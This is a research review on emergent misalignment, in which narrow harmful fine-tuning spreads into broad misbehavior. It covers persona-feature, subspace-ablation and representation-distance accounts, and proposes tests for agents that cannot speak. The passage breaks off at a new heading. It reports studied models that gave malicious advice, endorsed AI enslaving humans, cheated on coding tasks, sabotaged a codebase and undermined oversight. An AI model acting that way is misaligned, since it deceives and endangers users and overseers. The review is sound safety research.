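# Testing for broad generalization from narrow fine-tuning in non-linguistic agents

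## What would count as a broad change of character in a model that cannot speak

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears in a language model after further training on one narrow kind of harmful example. Researchers first described it in February 2025, in models that had learned to write insecure code and then also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Most work since then has studied language models and measured the effect by asking them questions. Many other AI systems, such as chess programs, maze-solving agents, robot controllers and video generators, cannot answer questions. It is still mostly unknown whether narrow training can change these systems as broadly, and what evidence would show that it had.

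Developers pretrain a language model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. They then fine-tune the network by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which usually show how it should respond. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples of one kind of behavior in one kind of situation.

Systems that act have a policy, which takes in an observation (a board position, a camera image) and returns a probability for each available action. Some policies come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Others come from behavior cloning, in which developers record demonstrators and train the policy to predict their actions. If π(a|o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, behavior cloning raises the average of log π(a|o) over the recorded pairs. Language model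 pretraining does the same with words in place of actions, which is one reason to suspect that findings about language models might carry over.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples. Each example paired a simple request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with a code-only reply that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same sort, which is what it was trained to do.

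Surprisingly, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck and which historical figures to invite to dinner. Across eight such questions, it did so 20% of the time on average, compared with 0% for the original model. But the same model often answered the same question harmlessly, and the Qwen model's rate was only around 5%. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the results, Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1 and also found it in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences.

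Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In the first, Betley and colleagues kept the requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. No misalignment appeared, so training on code was not enough to produce it. In the second, they kept the insecure replies but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model showed no misalignment on the main questions either. Since only the apparent purpose of the code had changed, they concluded that the intention behind it seems to matter.

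*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened the security-class result. It found that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-class data does give misaligned answers when the test questions contain cues from that training, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes. A legitimate purpose therefore restricts where the bad behavior appears but does not reliably prevent it.

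### Which measurements need language

Some of the test questions ask for opinions, such as three thoughts about humans and AI. Others ask for self-reports of the model's aims, traits or likely conduct; one offers the model a wish and asks what it wants most. Another language model then scores the answers. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and again for coherence. The researchers dropped answers with coherence below 50 and counted those with alignment below 30 as misaligned. A language model can do this scoring only because it has already learned from text a notion of what humans consider harmful.

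The security-class control also needs language, though less obviously. It changes the meaning of an act by changing the sentences around it, so it can't be used as is on a maze agent, which has no sentences to change.

Much of the method for testing language models can be used on a model that cannot speak. The *Nature* supplement also describes a finer measure, the probability that a model assigns to the harmful one of two continuations, such as hiring a hitman rather than seeing a therapist. A policy already assigns probabilities to actions, so an experimenter could give it a choice in which one action damages another agent, and compare the probability of that action before and after fine-tuning. This is a proposal; the supplement applies the measure only to text. The comparison with matched controls needs no change, and neither does repeating the training from different random starting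 points, which Betley and colleagues did ten times for the insecure-code model. Competence at ordinary tasks can be measured in place of coherence.

Evidence of a change in character can also come from what a model does instead of what it says. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes how Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then ran it in a real codebase, where it attempted sabotage. That model was a language model, but the evidence was its behavior. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) also does without a judge. Its small transformer handles artificial symbols, and an output counts as misaligned if it matches a fixed variant of the answer.

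Tests on a model that cannot speak lack the judge's ready-made idea of harm, so experimenters have to decide beforehand which outcomes count, such as collisions, blocked exits or food taken from another agent. One advantage is that collisions are easier to count than bad attitudes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers.

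### Spillover and disposition clusters

In a model that cannot speak, a broad change of character would be spillover that shifts a disposition cluster. Spillover is any change in behavior, whether harmful, helpful or meaningless, in situations that the narrow fine-tuning did not cover. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across different situations, and a disposition cluster is several dispositions that rise and fall together, as character traits do. Suppose fine-tuning teaches an agent to ram its rivals in a racing game, and it then also hoards food in a foraging game and shuts doors on its partners in a maze. This would start to count as a broad change of character if the training left the agent's skill intact and harmless training on the same races produced none of these changes.

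Domingues and colleagues supply a formula that needs no language. If a model shows some behavior at rate r before fine-tuning and at rate r′ after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the available room for worsening that fine-tuning used up. An agent that blocked its partner in 10% of trials before and 37% after has a shift of 0.3. Computing Δ separately for each behavior, over many fine-tuned models, shows which behaviors move together.

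Even in language models, bad dispositions move together only loosely. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, from deception to discrimination. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it was a poor guide to individual behaviors. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Requiring all of a robot's bad dispositions to rise in lockstep would therefore set a standard that the best-known cases of emergent misalignment fail. A fairer requirement is that several separately measured dispositions shift in the same direction, by more than in the controls.

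"Character" here means that pattern of measurements and implies nothing about an inner life. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies describing models in human terms often overinterpret them, partly because the concepts are ambiguous and there are too few causal tests. At least four other things can look like a shifted cluster.

Fine-tuning can cause harm by making a model less competent, without changing its character. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) describe a small model, fine-tuned on customer-support dialogues, that told a user it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. They attribute this answer to missing knowledge. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the model with the largest overall shift, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.67 percentage points on capability tests, so part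 of its shift may reflect lost skill. Similarly, a robot with a weakened grip will drop objects whether or not someone is underneath. Lost skill is a much weaker explanation for harm that takes skill to carry out, or that falls on others while the agent still does its own tasks well.

Hao and Andrews also exclude cases in which a model repeats surface features of its training in unrelated contexts. A model trained on risky financial advice may give such advice when asked what it wishes for, and models trained to produce database queries may answer personal questions with queries. A judge marks these answers as misaligned, though the models are only repeating what they were trained to produce. Similarly, a driving policy might learn to swerve at one junction and then swerve at all of them. Distinguishing a repeated habit from a broad change in disposition requires test situations in which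 the same disposition would produce different movements. If selfishness means turning left in one maze and standing still in another, a model that has only learned to turn left will not appear selfish in the second.

An agent retrained to collect a different object will change thousands of individual steps and may seem to have a new character. If it behaves as before in tasks where that object has no use, only its goal in one task has changed. A result from Dubiński and colleagues makes this criterion harder to apply. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Such misconduct is broad in content, but only a narrow range of prompts triggers it.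 A test for agents that cannot speak would therefore need new tasks both with and without the things the agent saw alongside the bad examples in training.

Any further training moves a network's weights, and some behaviors will worsen by chance. Repeated runs expose these accidental changes because their direction varies from run to run. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their error estimates omit this variation. An artifact that recurs in every run has to be caught with a control agent, trained on data that match the fine-tuning data in everything except the harm. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied reports that a little corrective training quickly restores good behavior, and found that most of the apparent recovery vanished once they controlled for response length. In an agent, the equivalent confound might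 be speed or episode length.

### Two accounts of why narrow training spreads

The character account holds that narrow training spreads because it selects a persona, a character that the model learned to simulate from human text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set it out in detail. Predicting human writing requires predicting many sorts of writers, so pretraining leaves a model able to simulate a large cast. Later training picks out one of them, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. Each fine-tuning example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. In the language of probability,

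odds of malice after an example = odds before × P(reply | malicious writer) / P(reply | well-meaning writer).

Suppose a malicious writer puts a security hole in half of all replies and a well-meaning writer puts one in a twentieth (the numbers are invented). Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the writer is malicious by ten. If the user has asked for insecure code, both writers supply it, so the ratio is close to one and the example provides almost no evidence about character. This accounts for the result of the security-class control. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strictest version of this view, in which fine-tuning consists only of such updating, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

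According to the shared-computation account, the effects of narrow training spread because different situations use the same internal features, whether or not those features represent a character. To first order, a small training step on one situation changes the output in another in proportion to how much both depend on the same weights (formally, the dot product of two gradients). This relationship doesn't require the model to process text or represent people. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) favor an explanation of this general type in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that harmful answers become rarer the farther a question is from the training data in the original model's internal representations.

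Evans points out that a model could fit the insecure-code examples by turning malicious only when it writes code. But because every example contains insecure code, the training never penalizes the model for turning malicious in general. This point can be part of both accounts, and it would also apply to a robot fine-tuned only on rough handling.

The character account and the shared-computation account are hard to separate in a language model, because a persona would itself consist of features that many situations share. They are easier to separate in a model that never saw text. Marks and colleagues point out that networks that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human demonstrations, had no personas to draw on. For such agents, the character account gives no reason to expect a change organized like a human vice. The shared-computation account predicts that training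 will also change behavior in other situations, most strongly in those the network processes most similarly, but these changes need not make moral sense together, and the agent might become both more reckless and more generous.

Agents trained to imitate human players or drivers are an intermediate case. Their training data contains no text, but it does record human behavior, and a policy that imitates many people may learn to infer who is acting from how they act. The character account predicts no shift of character in these agents if it is strictly a claim about text. A wider version, which includes characters learned from behavior, predicts spillover in the ways the demonstrators differed from one another.

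A harmful cluster that appeared repeatedly in a text-free agent would show that personas learned from text are not necessary for broad generalization, though they might still drive it in language models. The absence of a cluster would be harder to interpret, because the network could simply be too small. According to the *Nature* supplement, the effect grows with model size and almost disappears in GPT-4o-mini, and agents trained from scratch in laboratories are usually far smaller than that.

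### How much language a system contains

How much an experiment can say about the two accounts depends on how much human text went into the system.

| Language content | Systems | Where text enters | What a harmful cluster could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maze agents, most chess policies | Nowhere | Text personas are not needed |
| Some | Text-conditioned video models | Captions and prompts | Ambiguous: captions may name traits and moods |
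| Much | Vision-language-action models | The pretrained model underneath | Either account could explain it |

Some chess-playing models are language models that were also trained on game records and commentary. Video models that take written prompts learn from captioned clips, and a caption such as "an angry man slams a door" links the word "angry" to a way of moving. Such captions provide some information about character, though much less than a library of novels would.

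Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text, which developers then fine-tune on expert demonstrations. It is uncertain how much of the original model's language ability survives this fine-tuning. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) tries to limit the loss of pretrained knowledge by using a frozen copy of the original model to keep the new one's internal representations in place. It also describes robot policies with separate outputs for language and movement, which can disagree. For example, the language output may predict "left" when the arm is about to go right. Interviewing such a robot about its intentions would provide only weak evidence, even though it can talk.

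## Do language models generalize through characters learned from text?

Whether to expect broad spillover in a maze agent never trained on text depends largely on which of the two accounts of language models is right. There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning of language models acts on an internal structure that the model already had and uses across many topics. The evidence that this structure represents a character is weaker, and the evidence that the model learned it from stories about people is mostly correlational.

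### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their version of the character account the persona selection model. It covers stranger cases than training on insecure code. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names may also state that the United States has 38 states, which makes sense if the training made the Assistant a character from the nineteenth century.

They also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on many paraphrases of the statement that the AI assistant Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included only descriptions of this behavior and no demonstrations. Similarity between situations doesn't obviously explain that, and nothing like it could happen in an agent that reads no descriptions. It is probably the clearest case of generalization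 that depends on text about a character.

Generalization also depends on whether the training prompts request the bad behavior. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also expressed a desire for world domination. According to Marks and colleagues, this desire disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating. This matches the original result of the security-class control.

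Marks and colleagues give two reasons why further training would reuse a character instead of building new goals. First, this training may teach a model little that is new, and mostly bring out abilities it gained in pretraining. Second, a model that can simulate many agents already has a flexible way of pursuing goals, which training can adapt much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They admit that the first reason is poorly understood. Donoway and colleagues (2025), for instance, found that small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities.

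Both reasons depend on what a model learned in pretraining, which need not come from text. A policy pretrained on recordings of human drivers might also have learned something worth reusing. But Marks and colleagues think their model could become less accurate for AIs whose work is far from human experience, such as those that read industrial sensors or genomic data.

One objection is that the persona selection model explains results more easily than it predicts them. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, and few are malicious. If the fine-tuned models had stayed well behaved, a supporter could have said that they had correctly inferred that the programmer was incompetent. A supporter can reply that only the change from before training matters, and that insecure examples should make a malicious character more likely, even if it remains unlikely. This gives the direction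 of the effect but not its size, so very little misalignment and a great deal of it would both fit.

It is also unclear how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. They report one experiment that fits neither view neatly. In a user message, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide whether it should solve a dice problem, which it tends to prefer, or write a script for poisoning a water supply. They then had the model finish the user's own sentence about how the coin had landed. It chose the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the underlying pretrained model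 typically gave each side about 50%.

Training on the Assistant's lines had therefore changed what the model wrote for another character. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles much. Still, the result fits poorly with a simple picture in which training edits one character and leaves the others alone, while the shared-computation account explains it as ordinary spillover.

### Persona features inside GPT-4o

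Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by looking for characters among GPT-4o's internal features. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and every field they tried produced broad misalignment. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the text that activates it most strongly gives a clue to its meaning.

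Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, and tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in this feature alone separated all of their misaligned models from all of their aligned ones.

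Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and the features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and one of the sarcasm features was more active in the models that gave more absurd answers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mixture of personas more than a single malicious one.

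Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens bad personas learned in pretraining, because the training rewards wrong advice and these personas make it more probable. The personas also produce other kinds of bad behavior, so that behavior becomes more probable too.

Every step of this explanation would still work if "persona" were replaced with "feature that many situations share". If a maze agent had a feature for ignoring whoever is in its way, training it to shove a rival in one maze could strengthen that feature, and the agent would then shove rivals elsewhere. The steering experiments establish that the toxic persona feature controls the behavior. Wang and colleagues interpret the feature as a character based on the passages that activate it. This interpretation is plausible, especially since the feature also responds to prompts that try to bypass a model's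 safeguards by assigning it a persona. But the method favors features formed in pretraining over newer ones, because the autoencoder was trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that features reused from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than ones formed later.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. An automatic grader rewarded it for insecure code or wrong advice. In earlier experiments, the fine-tuning examples came from a language model instructed to give bad answers, and might have carried other traces of that model's bad behavior. A reward is only a number and would not carry such traces, but the training still produced broad misalignment, more of it in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. In its reasoning, the misaligned model sometimes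 referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such personas much more often than models rewarded for correct advice.

The training signal therefore doesn't need to describe a character or contain any text, which is encouraging for attempts to reproduce the effect in agents trained by reward. But o3-mini had already learned from text, so the experiment can't show that a reward would have the same effect in a network that hasn't learned characters from text.

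A more realistic kind of reward training had a narrower effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was still more active in this model. When they mixed wrong answers into otherwise good training data, the feature was already substantially more active at 5% wrong answers, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when wrong answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

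### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. A stronger test would identify a persona structure before fine-tuning, then check whether emergent misalignment can form without it. Nadaf (2026) ran such a test on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

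Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, Nadaf collected many such differences and kept the four directions, in a space of 5,120 dimensions, that accounted for most of them. The four resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of the overlap lay outside a matching subspace for writing style, so tone alone did not explain it.

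The main experiment removed this subspace throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. If h is the vector of activations and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the model continues its computation with

h′ = h − UUᵀh,

which deletes whatever part of h lies in the subspace. Without the deletion, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. With it, none were. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning. As the dose rose, so did the misalignment rate, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

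This is the best evidence so far that emergent misalignment depends on something already in the model before the harmful training, but it is less clear what that is. The deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that the deletion may have removed the ability to represent any character, not only a misaligned one. An even simpler explanation may be that it removed the ability to represent recklessness, since the subspace came from a contrast between recklessness and caution. The fine-tuning data consisted of bad advice, so a model without that ability could not learn to be reckless about medicine and would have nothing to carry over to other topics.

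On that reading, the mechanism requires a shared feature for recklessness, which a driving policy could have without being trained on any stories. Language enters the experiment through Nadaf's method of finding the subspace, which was to describe a speaker in words.

When Nadaf deleted the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. The structure therefore seems more important for acquiring the behavior than for expressing it. Steering away from a direction can also have a different effect from deleting it. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who found that steering a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because the training compensated for the steering.

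Nadaf also measured how much the apparent intention behind the training data matters at the very start of training. Let M be the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions minus that of aligned answers. To first order, the first training step changes M by

∇M · u,

where u is the direction in which the step moves the weights. This is the quantity that the shared-computation account relies on, so the experiment bears on both accounts. The first step on insecure code raised M more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, and did so in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The character account predicts this difference, but it was only about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common. Relative to its size, a step on harmless chat pushed M up even more than one on insecure code. Most of the initial movement toward misaligned answers thus had nothing to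 do with malice, and Nadaf has no explanation for it. After full training, the models that had learned from educational code actually gave more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the models that had learned from insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of the original finding in GPT-4o.

The character account also predicts that bad behavior across several domains is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one domain. Nadaf's experiment gives this prediction at most weak support. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains and compared the result with the sum of four separately trained updates. Misaligned answers became more probable than the sum implied, but the comparison reversed when Nadaf also accounted for how much more probable aligned answers had become. The rate of misaligned answers was also not reliably higher than after training on a single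 domain.

### Where persona directions come from

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace could have come from that training rather than from pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined this question in a different model, OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions. The researchers looked for four traits in 17 of these versions: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Early versions can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a description of a person (for instance, that Alex intends to cause harm) and a situation to continue. For each trait, they took the difference between the average activations for continuations that showed the trait and for those that showed its opposite. This difference is a direction for the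 trait, called a persona vector.

Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The true onset may be earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Steering with the evil vector reached its full strength by about 12 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, while the humor vector still had little effect at the end. The vectors kept changing during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Even so, vectors from very early in pretraining could steer the finished assistant. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed broadly the same pattern, though its earliest available version was already 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

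These results support the claim that pretraining creates trait directions and later training reuses them. They provide little evidence about which text is responsible, a question Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open. By 12 billion tokens, a model has seen many stories, arguments and insults, as well as recipes and source code, so a feature for any common property of text would probably form early too.

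Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to identify those parts. They repeated the search for persona features in four open models and found individual features that could produce or suppress misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning reached at most 35%. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. They then ran a million web pages through the models and recorded which pages most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features.

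Many of those pages were about villains, domination and coercion, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites and first-person accounts of abuse. This fits the character account well. But the features linked to sarcasm responded to mockery and cynical criticism on all kinds of subjects, often in blogs and opinion posts. Such writing has a recognizable attitude but doesn't have to contain any characters.

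The link between the pages and the features is only a correlation. Pages that activate a feature may not have helped create it, and they may not even have been in the models' pretraining data, which the developers haven't published. To test whether training on such pages produces misalignment, Vetter and colleagues turned 1,000 of them into pairs of requests and replies, keeping the human-written content. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and replies inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on this synthetic data produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent.

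Synthetic data prepared in the same way but from random pages produced 4.0% in the same model. So the villainous content contributed, but it wasn't enough without the right form. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the effect of form comes from the question-and-answer format or from something about how a language model writes. They suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. A model would learn about a villain from that villain's monologue on a web page, but about the Assistant from a cruel reply to a user's question. That would support the character account, since otherwise simply adding more villainous text should have worked too. An equally good explanation is that training spreads best to situations that resemble it, and the test questions are also in question-and-answer format.

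### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues make the second explanation precise. They studied 12 combinations of six language models and four harmful fine-tuning datasets, with each model fine-tuned on one or more of the datasets. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the original model's activations for that question and its average activations for the training questions. The correlation between this distance and the evilness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73 on average, meaning that questions closer to the training questions tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the nearby questions weren't simply ones that invite evil answers.

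The measurement requires only a network with internal activations, not personas, so researchers could also make it in a chess program or a robot policy. Where the effects of fine-tuning spread according to the measured distance, an experimenter could predict which situations the fine-tuning will affect before running it.

Format had a large effect on how far the misalignment spread. Li and colleagues rewrote a dataset of bad medical advice and another of unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks in which the functions return the same content. They also rewrote the insecure-code data as requests for advice. These changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. On the simplest version of the character account, a person who gives dangerous medical advice inside a Python function should be about as malicious as one who gives it in a sentence. The format could also be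 evidence about the character, since a programmer who fills in a template with false medical rules may just be careless, but this doesn't explain why changing insecure code into advice also weakened the effect.

Li and colleagues also question whether there is a single internal direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction for a model trained on bad medical advice was similar to the one for bad financial advice (cosine 0.77) but almost unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

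Nadaf found that three separately fine-tuned models had shifted their activations in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, and took this as a sign of one underlying structure. All three had learned from bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports, so they may share only a way of being a bad adviser, which would be narrower than a character. However, the subspace Nadaf extracted for code before any fine-tuning overlapped substantially with those for other domains. A model might therefore have a general feature for reckless speakers that fine-tuning on code doesn't use much.

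A further experiment compared fine-tuning with prompting a model to be evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 when an instruction told the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when eight examples of evil answers preceded the question. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is different from adopting a general evil persona. They are probably right about a persona that applies equally everywhere, although individual models given the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The character account can also allow for a persona that is stronger in some contexts than in others. For example, a model could learn to write a person who is dishonest at work and kind at home.

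Distance has its own limits as an explanation. For the three advice datasets, though not for insecure code, the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, which leave more room for an evil answer. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change the answers considerably, and distance did not predict these changes. Li and colleagues could partly predict them only by fitting a new direction to the fine-tuned model's scores.

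A deeper problem with treating distance as a rival to the character account is that a language model's activations already reflect what it has learned about speakers. If two questions are close because the same sort of person would answer both badly, then distance measures the similarity that the character account relies on. The correlation shows that the spread is gradual and predictable, but it can't rule out that characters help determine which questions are close.

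### Overlapping features and easy solutions

Two other explanations do without characters altogether. One starts from superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be perpendicular. Suppose that training shifts the activations by an amount α along the direction d₁ of one feature. A second feature with direction d₂ then changes by

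α (d₁ · d₂),

which is more than zero if the two directions point partly the same way. Strengthening "insecure code" could thus also strengthen a neighboring feature such as "insults", without the model inferring anything about an author. Vetter and colleagues cite Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

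Such overlaps could occur in any network that represents many features in few dimensions. But it is unclear why the toxic features lie where they do. If networks place features close together when they often occur together, then the features of insecure code and insults might be close because the same people produce both. Human characters would then have shaped where the features lie during pretraining, even though fine-tuning makes no use of a character. In a maze agent, the features near a harmful one would depend on what occurs together in mazes, and might have nothing to do with harm.

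*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) argues for the other explanation, that a model learns the general solution, being harmful everywhere, more easily than the narrow one. Intuitively, the narrow solution is harder because it requires a rule for when to apply the bad behavior as well as the behavior itself. Agents that play games or control robots could well have the same tendency, but only if the network already has a simple way to be harmful in general. Nadaf suggests that the persona subspace makes the general solution easy in language models. A text-free agent would instead need some internal quantity, acquired in ordinary training, that raises harm across tasks. An agent that learned each task separately would have no such quantity, so the narrow solution would be the easiest for it to learn.

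### How robust the effect is

All of these explanations assume that the effect is reliable, which some researchers doubt. Rao and colleagues, who traced much of the apparent recovery after corrective training to answer length, argue that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work implied. Nadaf replies that the length difference came from the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated for their corrective training, not from the datasets earlier researchers used. Controlling for length therefore removes an apparent resistance to renewed harmful training, but not the original misalignment. Rao and colleagues also compared how similar the weight changes were across successive stages of training, but Nadaf objects that they reported no baseline. Nadaf's reply seems fair about the original effect, but it does not refute their criticism of the recovery experiments.

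Doubts about how reliably emergent misalignment appears are harder to answer. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found that it mostly does not appear across a range of open models, and Drake and Eberstadt, who found that its appearance depends on the fine-tuning method and on how much of the model that method can change. However, Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35% in four open models from three families, with all three datasets they tried. The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement, since advice seems to induce misalignment more effectively than code.

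If broad generalization from narrow fine-tuning appears only with some data formats and training methods, even in language models that have learned many characters from text, then failing to find it in one maze agent without language would be very weak evidence that characters are necessary.

### Pretraining on less text about AI

The most direct test would be to change the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did part of this in their study *Alignment Pretraining* by filtering out text about AI or adding more of it. Marks and colleagues report that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This supports the idea that models draw on characters in their training text. But emergent misalignment appeared in all four of the study's models after fine-tuning on narrow harmful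 data.

Stories about evil AI are therefore not necessary for the effect. The experiment doesn't test whether characters in general are necessary, because removing discussion of AI leaves nearly all of them in place. The models still read about murderers, con artists and sarcastic forum users, and Vetter and colleagues linked harmful features largely to pages of this kind. A model trained without discussion of AI can still make the Assistant behave like a human villain.

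Removing characters from a text corpus would mean removing fiction, biography, dialogue, and most news, reviews and opinion. The remaining text would still contain some information about the character of the people who wrote it. For example, a careless programmer makes similar mistakes in many files, so a model can predict the next line better if it infers how careful the programmer is. It could learn to do this from source code alone, without reading any descriptions of people.

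A further step would be to use only records that no person composed, such as weather-station readings, price series and computer-generated proofs. Another approach, similar to one Nadaf proposes, would keep ordinary subjects but change the pretraining data so that what an author is like in one domain no longer predicts what the author is like in another. For example, in a set of synthetic documents, dangerous medical advice could be equally likely to come from someone who writes insecure code and someone who writes secure code. These documents would give a model trained on them no basis for inferring anything about medical advice from insecure code. If fine-tuning on insecure code still made the model's medical advice dangerous, inference about an author could hardly be the cause. If it did not, the result would be ambiguous, because the change to the data might also have stopped the model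 from forming a shared feature for harm.

The opposite design, which keeps the connection between domains but removes the people, avoids this ambiguity. A hidden setting, with no name or personality, would determine whether a data source makes a certain kind of error in each of several unrelated tasks. A model could learn to infer this setting as it infers an author. If fine-tuning on errors in one task then produced errors in the others, a common hidden cause would be enough for broad generalization, and human character would be only one example of such a cause. The data would not need to contain words, and the artificial-symbol transformer of Askin and colleagues is a small system of roughly this kind.

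## A transformer trained only on artificial symbols

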